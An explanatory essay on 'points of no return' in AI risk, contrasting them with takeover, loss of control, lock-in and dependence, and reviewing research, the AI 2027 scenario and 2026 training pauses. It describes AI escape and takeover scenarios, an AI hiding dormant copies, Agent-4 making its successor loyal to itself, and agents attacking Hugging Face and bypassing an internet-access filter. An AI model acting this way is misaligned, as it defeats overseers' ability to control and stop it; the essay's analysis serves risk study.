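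The value of the advice about the hose depends on how fast the fire spreads. The student in the previous section could start work at once, or train first and start in year 6 with five times the productivity. Suppose the value of a year's work is proportional to her influence, which falls each year to a fraction r of what it was the year before. Over a long career, training is then worth 5 × r⁶ times as much as starting now. If she loses 40% of her influence every year, r is 0.6 and training is worth less than a quarter as much. If she loses 10% a year, it is worth about 2.7 times as much. The two options are equal at a loss of roughly 24% a year, so she needs to judge whether her influence will shrink faster or slower than that. She can do so without believing in a point of no return.

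## How it differs from AI takeover, loss of control, lock-in and dependence

AI takeover, loss of control, lock-in and dependence are easy to confuse with a point of no return. In an AI takeover, AI systems hold decisive power over the world against human wishes. In a loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Lock-in means that a set of values, rulers or institutions becomes fixed for a very long time. Dependence means relying on AI so heavily that people would not accept the consequences of switching it off.

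AI takeover, loss of control, lock-in and dependence all describe the state of the world, whereas a point of no return concerns what people can still do to prevent a bad outcome. Each of the four can therefore come before a point of no return, after it, or without one. In this table's examples, the bad outcome is an existential catastrophe.

| | Before the point of no return | After it | Without one |
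|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | An AI seizes power but needs people to run its power stations, so they can still stop it until it has robots | Nobody starts the necessary research in time, and an AI takes over seven years later | An AI seizes power, and people cut off its electricity and regain control for good |
| Loss of control | An AI copies itself onto servers worldwide, and people have three months before it can defend itself | Rival developers can no longer agree to hold back, and a year later one of their systems escapes | An AI escapes, and people remove every copy at enormous expense |
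| Lock-in | A permanent treaty forbids governments to restrict AI, and a dangerous system appears decades later | A regime crushes the last opposition that could have removed it, and its rule then becomes permanent | Every country bans slavery, and the ban lasts for ever |
| Dependence | Hospitals cannot work without AI, but engineers still have time to make it safe | Safety advocates lose the political argument, and the economy then comes to rely on unsafe AI | The economy relies on AI that stays safe, much as it relies on electricity |

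The first row changes if the goal is to prevent the takeover itself. The point of no return then comes at or before the takeover, and a takeover cannot happen without one.

### Loss of control by degrees

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research review that grew out of the 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park, describes loss of control as a scenario in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

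Suppose an AI is running on thousands of hidden servers, and the only way to stop it is to switch off the whole internet for a month. Officials who know this have a clear path to regaining control, so they haven't lost it under the 2025 wording, but they have under the 2026 wording because a month without the internet would be extremely costly. Either way, they haven't passed a point of no return as long as they are willing to switch it off.

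*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its emergency plan on whether regaining control is "extremely costly" or "impossible". If it is extremely costly, governments need a way to respond. They might first isolate the system, then shut down networks, and in the worst case cut the power supply, accepting catastrophic damage to avoid an existential catastrophe. If regaining control is impossible, no response will help, and only earlier preparation could have prevented the loss.

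Preparation can also make an otherwise impossible shutdown possible, though still extremely damaging. Gruetzemacher's examples include fitting power stations with physical shutdown controls that only people can operate. In the terms of the previous section, such controls add to the available means and so delay the point of no return. He also recommends food reserves and backup power, since leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect people to survive it. He acknowledges that an AI might leave dormant copies of itself on scattered devices. The shutdown would then have to last until people had found them all, and the reserves might run out first.

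Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the organisation Apollo Research, grade loss of control more finely. They took 12 scenarios from the literature and scored each for severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). From the results they derived three degrees:

- A **deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. It falls short of the economic damage at which the US government speaks of a national-level event.
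- A **bounded** loss of control causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- A **strict** loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Persistence is the closer of the two scores to the idea of a point of no return, but it measures how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has started. The last chance to prevent it may have come years earlier.

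The three degrees also leave a gap, because an event can be permanent without being severe. An AI program might copy itself so widely that nobody could ever delete it, while doing no harm beyond wasting electricity. A more serious omission is a future in which humanity survives permanently under a mediocre machine government. Bostrom would call that an existential catastrophe, and Gruetzemacher counts dystopias and the marginalisation of humanity among his impossible cases, but it is hard to place in a scheme whose top degree is extinction. Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain to score.

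They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough resources and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. People would have to keep this vulnerability from turning into a loss of control indefinitely, through monitoring, testing and emergency plans.

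If the chance of a trigger is 1% a year, the chance of at least one over 50 years is 39%. If good monitoring cuts the annual chance to 0.1%, the 50-year chance falls to 5%. People in a state of vulnerability may therefore still have a great deal of influence, and they have not passed a point of no return. But they have to use that influence every year for as long as the systems run.

Other definitions are much looser. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The loss need not last, so a developer who could not shut down a model for ten minutes might qualify. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that even a chatbot getting around one of its own guardrails is technically a loss-of-control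 event. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "lost control" alone whether a company can regain control of its AI, or what it would have to sacrifice to do so.

### Losing control when no AI gains it

All these definitions concern control over an AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. For example, a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will go hungry despite having power over the fields. By this definition, humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupts the processes through which people get what they want.

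Suppose the supermarkets in a city let AI systems order their stock. Each system orders extra flour when it predicts a shortage, and the extra orders cause the shortage. Residents can't get the bread they want, so they have lost some control, but none of the systems has gained power or even pursued a goal its owner would object to.

If the supermarkets still employ people who can order by hand, the city recovers within days. But suppose they have dismissed these people, training replacements takes eight weeks, and the city has enough food for three. The training had to start at least five weeks before the shortage began. By the time the shortage begins, the city has passed a point of no return for a famine, even though no AI has taken over.

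Chin and colleagues list four things that control requires. People must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and the parts of the system must work towards compatible goals. In the city, decision-making failed first, because the systems' predictions led to orders that made the predictions come true. Once the staff who could order by hand had gone, nobody had the capacity to intervene either.

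Chin and colleagues' definition of loss of control is very broad. It also covers a drought that leaves a city without bread, and they accept that the potential for loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time. They treat it as a matter of degree that depends on who has lost control and at what level. For example, a family that cannot buy its usual bread may still be able to feed itself. The definition is useful for tracing how AI could do harm without seizing power, but it does not show whether people can recover.

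### Able to stop it, and willing to stop it

In *AI Timelines and Points of no return* (2025), Gabriel Alfour distinguishes a hard point of no return from a soft one. After the hard point, AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to prevent people from switching them off. After the soft point, people could still switch them off but no longer want to, because the systems have become too entwined with the economy, the military, international politics or even romantic relationships. Alfour thinks the soft point will probably come first and is about as hard to come back from, and that people who worry about AI pay too little attention to it.

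The hard point depends on the AI's capabilities and people's means of shutting it down, while the soft point depends on how much people would lose in a shutdown and how much loss they are willing to accept.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how giving up AI could become harder. Companies first let AI write emails, then supervise projects and departments, and finally run supply chains too complex for any person to manage. A company that keeps people in charge falls behind its competitors, so it has little choice but to follow. As AI-run businesses speed up, the others need even more AI to keep up.

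Hendrycks and colleagues call the end of this process "irreversible entanglement", when essential infrastructure no longer works without AI and people have lost the skills to run it themselves. Shutting the AI down would cut off their livelihoods, much as shutting down the power grid would today. Armed forces face the same problem, because a military without AI would lose to one with it. Nobody seizes power, and every step looks sensible to the people who take it.

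Suppose that switching off AI would cost a country 2% of its annual output today, and that this cost doubles every two years. Voters will accept up to 10% in calm times and up to 30% after a serious accident. The cost passes 10% after about four and a half years and 30% after nearly eight. In year 6 it is 16%, so voters would normally refuse a shutdown, but an accident could still change their minds. In year 9 it is 45%, and voters would refuse even after an accident.

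If the country halves the cost by keeping backup systems and trained staff, both dates move two years later. Bengio and colleagues mention that some researchers suggest "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its employees depend too much on AI. A hospital that regularly worked a day without AI would find out which skills its staff had lost while someone could still teach them.

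"Irreversible" also seems too strong if people have time. Britain could not have switched off its coal-fired power stations overnight when they produced most of its electricity, but it replaced them over several decades and closed the last one in 2024. A country might replace unsafe AI with safer AI in the same way. Entanglement rules out a sudden shutdown, so it is dangerous mainly when a system has to stop within days.

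Gruetzemacher does not treat dependence as final either. He includes it among the accidental losses of control from which people can recover at extreme cost, and he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. Circuit breakers would work for the flour orders, because the shortage would ease once the systems stopped reacting to one another. They would help less in an economy that cannot function without AI, because they would cut off services that people rely on.

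Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rival states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, and they consider sabotage relatively easy. A rival that does not depend on a system could therefore stop it even if its owners never would. In that case, the owners would have passed the soft point, but humanity as a whole would not have. However, attacking another country's data centres could start a war.

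### How people could lose the power to object

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that even steady, undramatic progress in AI could permanently deprive people of influence. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, both because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour. Kulveit and colleagues think we overlook how much this dependence protects us because we have never lived without it.

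Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. A government funded by taxes on this work has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does the work, the government can tax AI profits instead and has less reason to care what citizens want. Strikes lose their force when employers can replace workers with AI, as do boycotts when consumers have a smaller share of the money.

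Changes in one area make the others worse. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on influencing laws and public opinion. Favorable laws then lead to more automation and profit. Firms and students also stop investing in skills that AI is about to acquire, which makes people less able to compete even before AI arrives.

People might not notice for a long time that they are losing influence over the economy, because they could be getting richer. Suppose an economy grows from 100 units to 1,000 while the share that goes to humans falls from 90% to 15%. Their income rises from 90 units to 150, but they direct less than a sixth of all spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment".

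It can turn into "absolute disempowerment", in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. Suppose food used to cost people 9 of their 90 units. If AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until food costs twenty times as much, the same food costs 180 units, more than the 150 people now have.

In this scenario, the point of no return comes when people can no longer force a change of course, possibly well before food becomes unaffordable. It would be hard to date because elections might continue and incomes might still be rising. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a more abrupt version of gradual loss of control, in which small disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

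Where a government gets its money plausibly affects how it treats its citizens, but this is a tendency with exceptions. Several governments that live on oil revenue hold no free elections, while Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil states still need soldiers and officials, so they don't show what would happen if a government needed nobody.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. The disruption these scenarios describe could interrupt that progress, for example if unemployed voters elected a government that restricted AI. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that whoever resists will lose out to competitors who do not, and that companies will use their growing wealth to prevent such restrictions. Both points suggest that resistance will be difficult, but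 neither shows that it must fail. Its success depends heavily on whether people react while governments still need their taxes and work.

### Can a lack of will be final?

A reader objected to Alfour's soft point, arguing that political will fluctuates. Even if no government wants to stop AI today, one might in five years, so a lack of will can hardly be a point of no return.

Alfour blamed his own writing for the misunderstanding. He meant a situation in which everything is so captive that "there's not really any independent will to govern left anymore", not one in which nobody happens to want to regulate AI.

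This answers the objection as far as the definition goes. In the example of the country with rising shutdown costs, the reader imagines voters who would accept a cost of 10% in one year and 30% in another. Alfour imagines a country in which nobody can weigh the costs independently any more, perhaps because officials get their advice, money and news from AI systems or the companies that sell them. Chin and colleagues would say that such a country has lost the ability to set goals, so it could be out of control even with a working off switch.

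From outside, however, a government that has lost the capacity to want to stop AI looks the same as one that just doesn't want to. Only something like a serious accident would reveal the difference, so it is hard to support a claim that the capacity has already gone. One commenter thought the soft point of no return had clearly passed. Alfour considered it quite inconceivable by then that a single country would take the lead against superintelligence on its own.

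The reader who raised the objection could easily imagine a country deciding to stop AI. A Chinese leader could order a secret study of how to stop superintelligence and commit the country to acting on the results, or voters who had lost their jobs could elect an anti-AI government. The reader admitted that elections might come too late and that a ban might not stop a small developer. Still, as long as such decisions are possible, the will to stop AI is absent but could return.

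The hard and soft points can also merge. If some people wanted to switch the systems off and others depended on them, the first group might face resistance from both the AI and the people defending it. An AI too weak to protect itself could then be safe from shutdown because enough of the population, or of the army, protected it.

### A suspect system in *AI 2027*

The outcome of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, depends on a decision of this kind. A leading American company finds inconclusive evidence that Agent-4, the AI that does most of its research, is working against it. A Chinese competitor is about two months behind, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

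The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps using Agent-4, which designs its successor to be loyal to Agent-4, and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, the company goes back to older, more transparent models and then builds safer ones.

When the company makes the decision, it can still switch Agent-4 off, so it has not passed the hard point. Doing so is difficult because a pause of more than two months would use up its whole lead. A commenter on Alfour's essay placed the point of no return at the moment when the company in effect declares Agent-4 innocent. That moment fits the definition of a point of no return as a loss of influence, and it comes well before anyone dies.

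The same commenter noted that if nobody had caught Agent-4, the point of no return would have come earlier, when the company decided how much computation to spend on checking its alignment. The company could still have shut Agent-4 down after that, but would have had no reason to. Even after a shutdown, the second ending would have had its own point of no return if one of the safer replacements had also been misaligned and had designed its successor to share its aims.

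The scenario shows how the ability to stop could go unused, but it can't show how likely this is because it is fiction. A real company might have clearer evidence or a longer lead. The writers also said they did not endorse many of the actions in the second ending, and that it rested on optimistic technical assumptions about alignment.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a widely used model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Users who liked the old model protested, and OpenAI soon brought it back for paying customers. People have cited this as evidence that the soft point is near or has already passed, because users stopped a company from switching off an AI.

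The attachment was real for some users, but the broader evidence on emotional dependence is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that some studies link heavy use of AI companions to loneliness and emotional dependence, while others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect. In a survey of 404 regular users of AI companions, the most common reasons for continuing to use them were enjoyment and curiosity.

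OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, and this time it did not reverse the decision. The protest had delayed the retirement by about six months. The company lost its willingness to switch the model off and then regained it, which supports the point a reader made to Alfour that will fluctuates.

The GPT-4o case is weak evidence about dependence on AI as a whole. Users who lost GPT-4o could move to a newer model the same day. After a soft point of no return in Alfour's sense, people would be unwilling to give up AI systems that were dangerous but had no replacement. OpenAI was also deciding about a product, and nobody had suggested that keeping GPT-4o for another six months might lead to an existential catastrophe.

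### The training pauses of 2026

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer and autumn of 2026 were a more serious test. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

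OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the pause lasted two weeks and covered work to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during its own tests. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

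On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would also pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

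These companies could evidently still stop their systems, at least during training, and they were willing to lose weeks in a highly competitive industry, so neither had passed the hard point. The July attack was probably a loss of control under the looser definitions, but not under the definition used by Bengio and colleagues, because OpenAI regained control without extreme cost.

The attack on Hugging Face does bear on how likely a more serious loss of control is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence pointed towards the risk but had serious limitations. One limitation was that no study gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory. The attack happened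 outside the laboratory and involved newer systems. But the agents were in a hacking test, so the attack is weaker evidence of what a system would do when nobody had asked it to hack anything.

The dates also show that stopping a system depends on noticing what it is doing. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. An AI that could do irreparable damage in a few days would have had enough time to do it.

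The pauses are less clear evidence about dependence. They were partial and, in the summer, short. OpenAI resumed its largest run after the August hold and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than three weeks before the next incident. A company that stops training a new model mainly gives up future income, while its customers keep using the old one. To test whether people can still do without AI, a developer would have to switch off a service that hospitals or banks already relied on, and keep it off despite their complaints.

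## Does a point of no return require AI?

Points of no return in general do not require AI. A nuclear war that killed everyone would end people's ability to prevent extinction, and it could happen in a world without AI. But somebody who asks whether AI is needed may be asking more narrowly whether AI has to cause the crossing, be the danger that people can no longer avert, or make the result permanent.

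| | Does AI cause the crossing? | Is AI the danger? | Does AI make the result permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Only if AI helps to start it, for example by raising a false alarm | No | No, if everyone dies. If some people survive, they might rebuild |
| Engineered pandemic | Only if AI helps somebody to make the germ | No | No, for the same reasons |
| World dictatorship | Only if AI helps the rulers to win power | No, the rulers are | Disputed |
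| Collapse of AI safety efforts | Not if the cause is, say, a financial scandal | Yes | Yes, if AI systems then rule for good. Extinction would be permanent anyway |

An example for the bottom row is a fraud that bankrupts the main funders of AI safety research, ten years before an unaligned AI takes over. AI is the danger in this case, but it played no part in ending the research. Conversely, a dictator might conquer the world with ordinary weapons and only later acquire the AI police force that keeps his heirs in power forever. In that case, no AI with aims of its own ever threatened anyone, but without AI people might have regained their freedom.

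In his foreword to the essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the astronomer Martin Rees described the dangers in the top two rows. He wrote that the nuclear threat will always be with us because it rests on public scientific ideas from the 1930s, and that cheap methods of making lethal germs might let a single fanatic cause a catastrophe. Neither danger involved AI, which he covered separately in three sentences. He advised readers to keep their minds open to it, "or at least ajar".

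### AI-induced points and the others

In a note at the end of his 2020 post, Kokotajlo wrote that he should have distinguished "AI-induced" points of no return from others. He thought people should read forecasts of AI timelines and debates about takeoff speeds as referring to AI-induced points, since both are about AI. He thought someone deciding whether to go to graduate school should weigh both kinds.

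Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance of an AI-induced point of no return and a 1% chance of another kind. The chance that an AI-induced point has occurred reaches 50% after about 13.5 years, and the chance that either kind has occurred reaches 50% after about 11.3 years. If an international crisis raises the annual non-AI risk to 3%, the combined estimate drops from 11.3 years to 8.5, although nothing about AI has changed. A forecaster who published only the combined estimate would seem to have learned something about AI. But a student who needs six years of training should use the combined risk, since a nuclear war would ruin her plans too. Her chance of finishing before any point of no return is 69% before the crisis and 61% after it.

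Nuclear war and pandemics differ from AI takeover in both cause and danger, so Kokotajlo's note doesn't settle how to treat cases where only the cause or only the danger is AI. If "AI-induced" means that people cross the point because of what AI systems can do or are used for, the funders' bankruptcy is not AI-induced. The student would still want to know about it, and a forecaster who watched only AI capabilities would not foresee it.

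### Ord's estimates by source

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimates the chance that each source would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years.

| Source | Chance |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
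| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars together | 1 in 10,000 |

Unaligned AI is the largest risk in Ord's estimates, but removing it would leave a risk of about 9%, assuming the other risks are independent. That is roughly half his total of one in six. His figure for nuclear war is low because it leaves out wars from which humanity would recover.

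Ord warned that any of these numbers could easily be three times too high or too low. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk, he judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen since the book came out.

### The argument that permanent rule needs AI

Extinction is permanent without anything to maintain it, but if people survive under a bad regime, something has to keep that regime in place. There is a serious argument that only AI could do this permanently. Every regime so far has either ended or could still end because its ruler dies, later rulers are weaker or gradually come to want something else, the population revolts, or a rival wins. Advanced AI could remove all of these threats, and if nothing else could, a dictatorship can become permanent only with AI.

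In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes how past totalitarian regimes ended or became milder. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war, and Hitler faced no serious opposition at home. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes became milder because of who came next. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng moved China towards a market economy, and Gorbachev began moderate reforms that he then lost control of. Caplan rejects the idea that the Soviet and Chinese systems changed because they didn't work, since both regimes were very secure while they starved millions of people to death.

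He thinks the successors were milder largely because freer countries existed. Senior officials could see that people abroad were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea has, but it then falls behind its rivals and may eventually lose to them.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) explain how AGI could get a regime out of this trap. They assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and that the regime already dominates the world militarily and economically.

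Such a regime would not have to worry about death or succession, because AI systems don't age and the regime could store copies of them in many places. In his essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind, or trained an AI to closely imitate his personality, and then staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

To prevent drift, the regime could keep an AI that understood its original aims and start a fresh copy whenever it faced a difficult decision. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US constitution. The regime could also let several copies vote. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of having drifted. If five copies vote and drift independently, the chance that most have drifted is about 1 in 100,000. But if one persuasive argument would change all five, the chance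 is still 1%. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a cautious regime could keep its AI systems away from such arguments, if necessary by halting progress in philosophy.

A revolt would be hopeless because AI systems would do the work of soldiers, police and power-station engineers, so nobody could bring the regime down by refusing to cooperate. The regime could also assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, chips that could do roughly as much computation as a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost $87,600 a year, and watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion, seven times the output of the world economy. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, watching everyone would cost 7% of that output. Finnveden and colleagues report that the price of computing has historically fallen by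 a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and they doubt that a regime would need to watch everyone so closely.

The dominance they assume removes the threat from rivals. MacAskill adds that a regime might not need to dominate the world if defence became much easier than attack, because several regimes could then last indefinitely side by side.

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a regime could preserve information about its aims and fend off its opponents. They are less sure that it could keep its AI systems loyal, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. If nobody learns how, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, so AI might still make the outcome permanent. But a misaligned AI could have trouble passing on its aims to its successors, and its rule might not be stable.

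Holden Karnofsky made an earlier case for AI-enabled lock-in in his series of essays on why this could be the most important century. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he conceded that his account was "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is far more thorough, but it focuses on what would be feasible and only briefly discusses how likely anyone is to bring lock-in about.

Even if Finnveden and colleagues are right about all of this, they have shown only that AI would be enough. The argument also requires that nothing else would be enough, which they do not claim. They think AI well below human level in some areas could plausibly be enough, as could "just the right combination of non-AI technologies".

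### Does the regime have to last for ever?

An existential catastrophe has to be permanent, but there can also be a point of no return for a lesser outcome, such as three centuries of tyranny from which humanity later recovers.

People who write about "stable" regimes often don't mean permanent ones. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the subject, uses the term for a regime that stays in power for centuries or millennia, and Caplan asks about 1,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, a regime needs a yearly risk of falling of about 1 in 1,400, compared with about 1 in 1.4 million for a million years. The Soviet Union lasted roughly 70 years. A regime with a 1 in 70 chance of falling each year would have less than one chance in a million of lasting 1,000 years, so even the shorter span would require a regime to be much more durable than those of the past.

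The regime can make the improvement in stages. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can entrench themselves for only 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, then those 20 to secure 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose the leaders have a 20% chance of losing power in the first ten years, 10% in the next 20 and 5% in the next 40, and so on, with each period twice as long and the risk half as large. They then have about a 65% chance of never losing power. If the risk stayed at 20% per decade, they would have an 11% chance of still ruling after a century.

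The point of no return may therefore come before anybody has the technology that makes the regime permanent. MacAskill gives a hopeful example. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted more than two centuries. If the country built superintelligence first and used AI to enforce institutions based on those values, the founders would have shaped the distant future before computers existed. A dictator could do the same with worse values, and AI would then make the result permanent without having caused the world to pass the point of no return.

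The rulers may still be able to change course. MacAskill points out that people with power might keep shaping society in the same way forever, simply because they never want to do otherwise. In that case, only their subjects would have passed a point of no return.

### Could a dictatorship last without AI?

Cameras and informers alone would probably not be enough to create a point of no return. The East German secret police employed about 90,000 people to watch a population of 16 million, and the regime still fell. Caplan argues that better surveillance would make it easier to root out dissent but do little to prolong a regime's life. After Stalin, the Soviet Union could keep its population in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The main threat to the regime was sceptics inside the party who hid their views until they reached the top.

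In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours lists surveillance and autonomous weapons alongside advanced AI as technologies that might let a powerful totalitarian state make itself stable. These technologies overlap, because an autonomous weapon needs some form of AI, and without AI a billion cameras would need an enormous number of people to watch the footage.

Caplan's own list is a stronger challenge to the claim that a point of no return requires AI, because nothing on it obviously requires AI. Brain scans might expose hidden sceptics, and new psychiatric drugs might make people docile. A regime could use genetic tests to keep independent thinkers out of the party, or breed loyal citizens in test tubes. Medicine might also keep the leader alive, so that the regime rarely needed a successor.

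Each of these has a weakness. People have to operate the brain scanners, and somebody has to check that the operators are loyal. Genes influence political views but do not determine them. A leader who never aged could still lose power in other ways. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. That average is less reassuring for leaders like Stalin and Mao, who had already dealt with the other threats to their rule. An ageless leader with a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of dying by accident or murder would have an even chance of living for almost 1,400 years.

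Caplan thinks rivals matter more than any of these technologies. He puts the chance that a totalitarian world government emerges in the next 1,000 years and lasts for at least 1,000 at 5%. If the number of independent countries does not fall, his estimate drops to 0.1%, and if it falls to one, it rises to 25%, which is 250 times as high. Cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality makes much less difference. With it, his estimate is 3% if parents are free to decide how to use it and 10% if governments regulate it extensively. (His figures also imply that he gives the world at most a 20% chance of ending up with a single government, since 25% of anything higher would already exceed his overall 5%.)

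Caplan admits that these are guesses, but the route to very long tyranny he describes does not need AI at any stage. Countries could merge peacefully, as he thinks Europe is slowly doing, and the resulting world government could then decay into totalitarianism. With no rivals, it could let science and the economy stagnate, which he thinks might make it more stable.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would prevent the country from keeping its monopoly long enough. MacAskill disagrees, at least about AI. If AI speeds up its own development, he expects even a small lead to grow quickly into a decisive advantage. Who is right depends on whether the leader advances faster than the others can copy it.

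So the claim that only AI could keep a regime in power is weak for a span of 1,000 years but much stronger for a million. Caplan's methods rely on people to carry them out in every generation, and even a tiny chance of failure in each one adds up over tens of thousands of generations. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem by relying on AI instead of people.

Caplan also warns that fear of other catastrophes could lead people to create a world government, which might be the greater danger. His warning would apply to a global authority set up to control AI. Bostrom replied that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement does. Caplan agreed that a world government would begin democratically, but he worried about what would happen if it stopped being democratic when no free country was left.

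### Collapse without recovery

After a nuclear war or a pandemic, the survivors might never rebuild civilisation. Ord counts such a collapse as an existential catastrophe, and it requires neither AI nor a ruler who wants things to stay as they are. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every permanent loss short of extinction requires AI, but not to the narrower claim that permanent rule requires AI.

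But even a terrible collapse may not be permanent. If the survivors had only a 1% chance of rebuilding in any given century, they would have a 63% chance of rebuilding within 10,000 years and a 99% chance within 50,000. For the collapse to be permanent, the chance of rebuilding would have to be far lower, or keep falling. Some people have suggested it could be lower because the survivors might lack easily reached coal and oil. That would slow them down, but they would also find refined metal in the ruins, and perhaps books explaining how to use it.

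MacAskill extends this reasoning to extinction. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation on Earth. Humanity's own potential would still be permanently lost. Survivors of a collapse would keep that potential for as long as their population lasted, and the surest way to lose it would be to die out before rebuilding.

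## Could a social shift against AI safety concern be enough?

A social shift could be enough, whether or not AI caused it. If the people who build and govern AI stop listening to warnings about it and don't listen again until it is too late to act, those who wanted to reduce the risk have passed their point of no return.

How likely this is depends on how easily people become unwilling to consider AI safety concerns and how long they stay that way. Researchers have run large experiments on AI persuasion since 2020, and American politics in 2025 and 2026 tested whether the people in charge were still willing to consider those concerns.

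### How better persuasion could close minds

Kokotajlo (2020) gave the fullest account of the mechanism in *Persuasion Tools*, a post from the month after he proposed the point of no return. Some of the tools he had in mind test thousands of messages and keep those that work, as political campaigns already do, while others choose which news a person sees. A chatbot could argue with people directly, and a "coach" could listen to a conversation and tell a human what to say next. Most of these tools existed in a weak form in 2020.

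The first step is that propaganda and censorship become cheaper and more effective. Kokotajlo uses both words broadly, for the main ways an ideology keeps its followers and wins new ones. He thinks most propaganda is true, and that selective reporting does more harm than fake news. Censorship becomes cheaper when a platform's owner can have a language model read every post instead of paying people to do it.

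Factions then use the tools on their own members as well as on outsiders. Kokotajlo expects many people to choose to use them on themselves, to strengthen their existing beliefs. Followers become harder to win over, and the conflict between factions gets worse.

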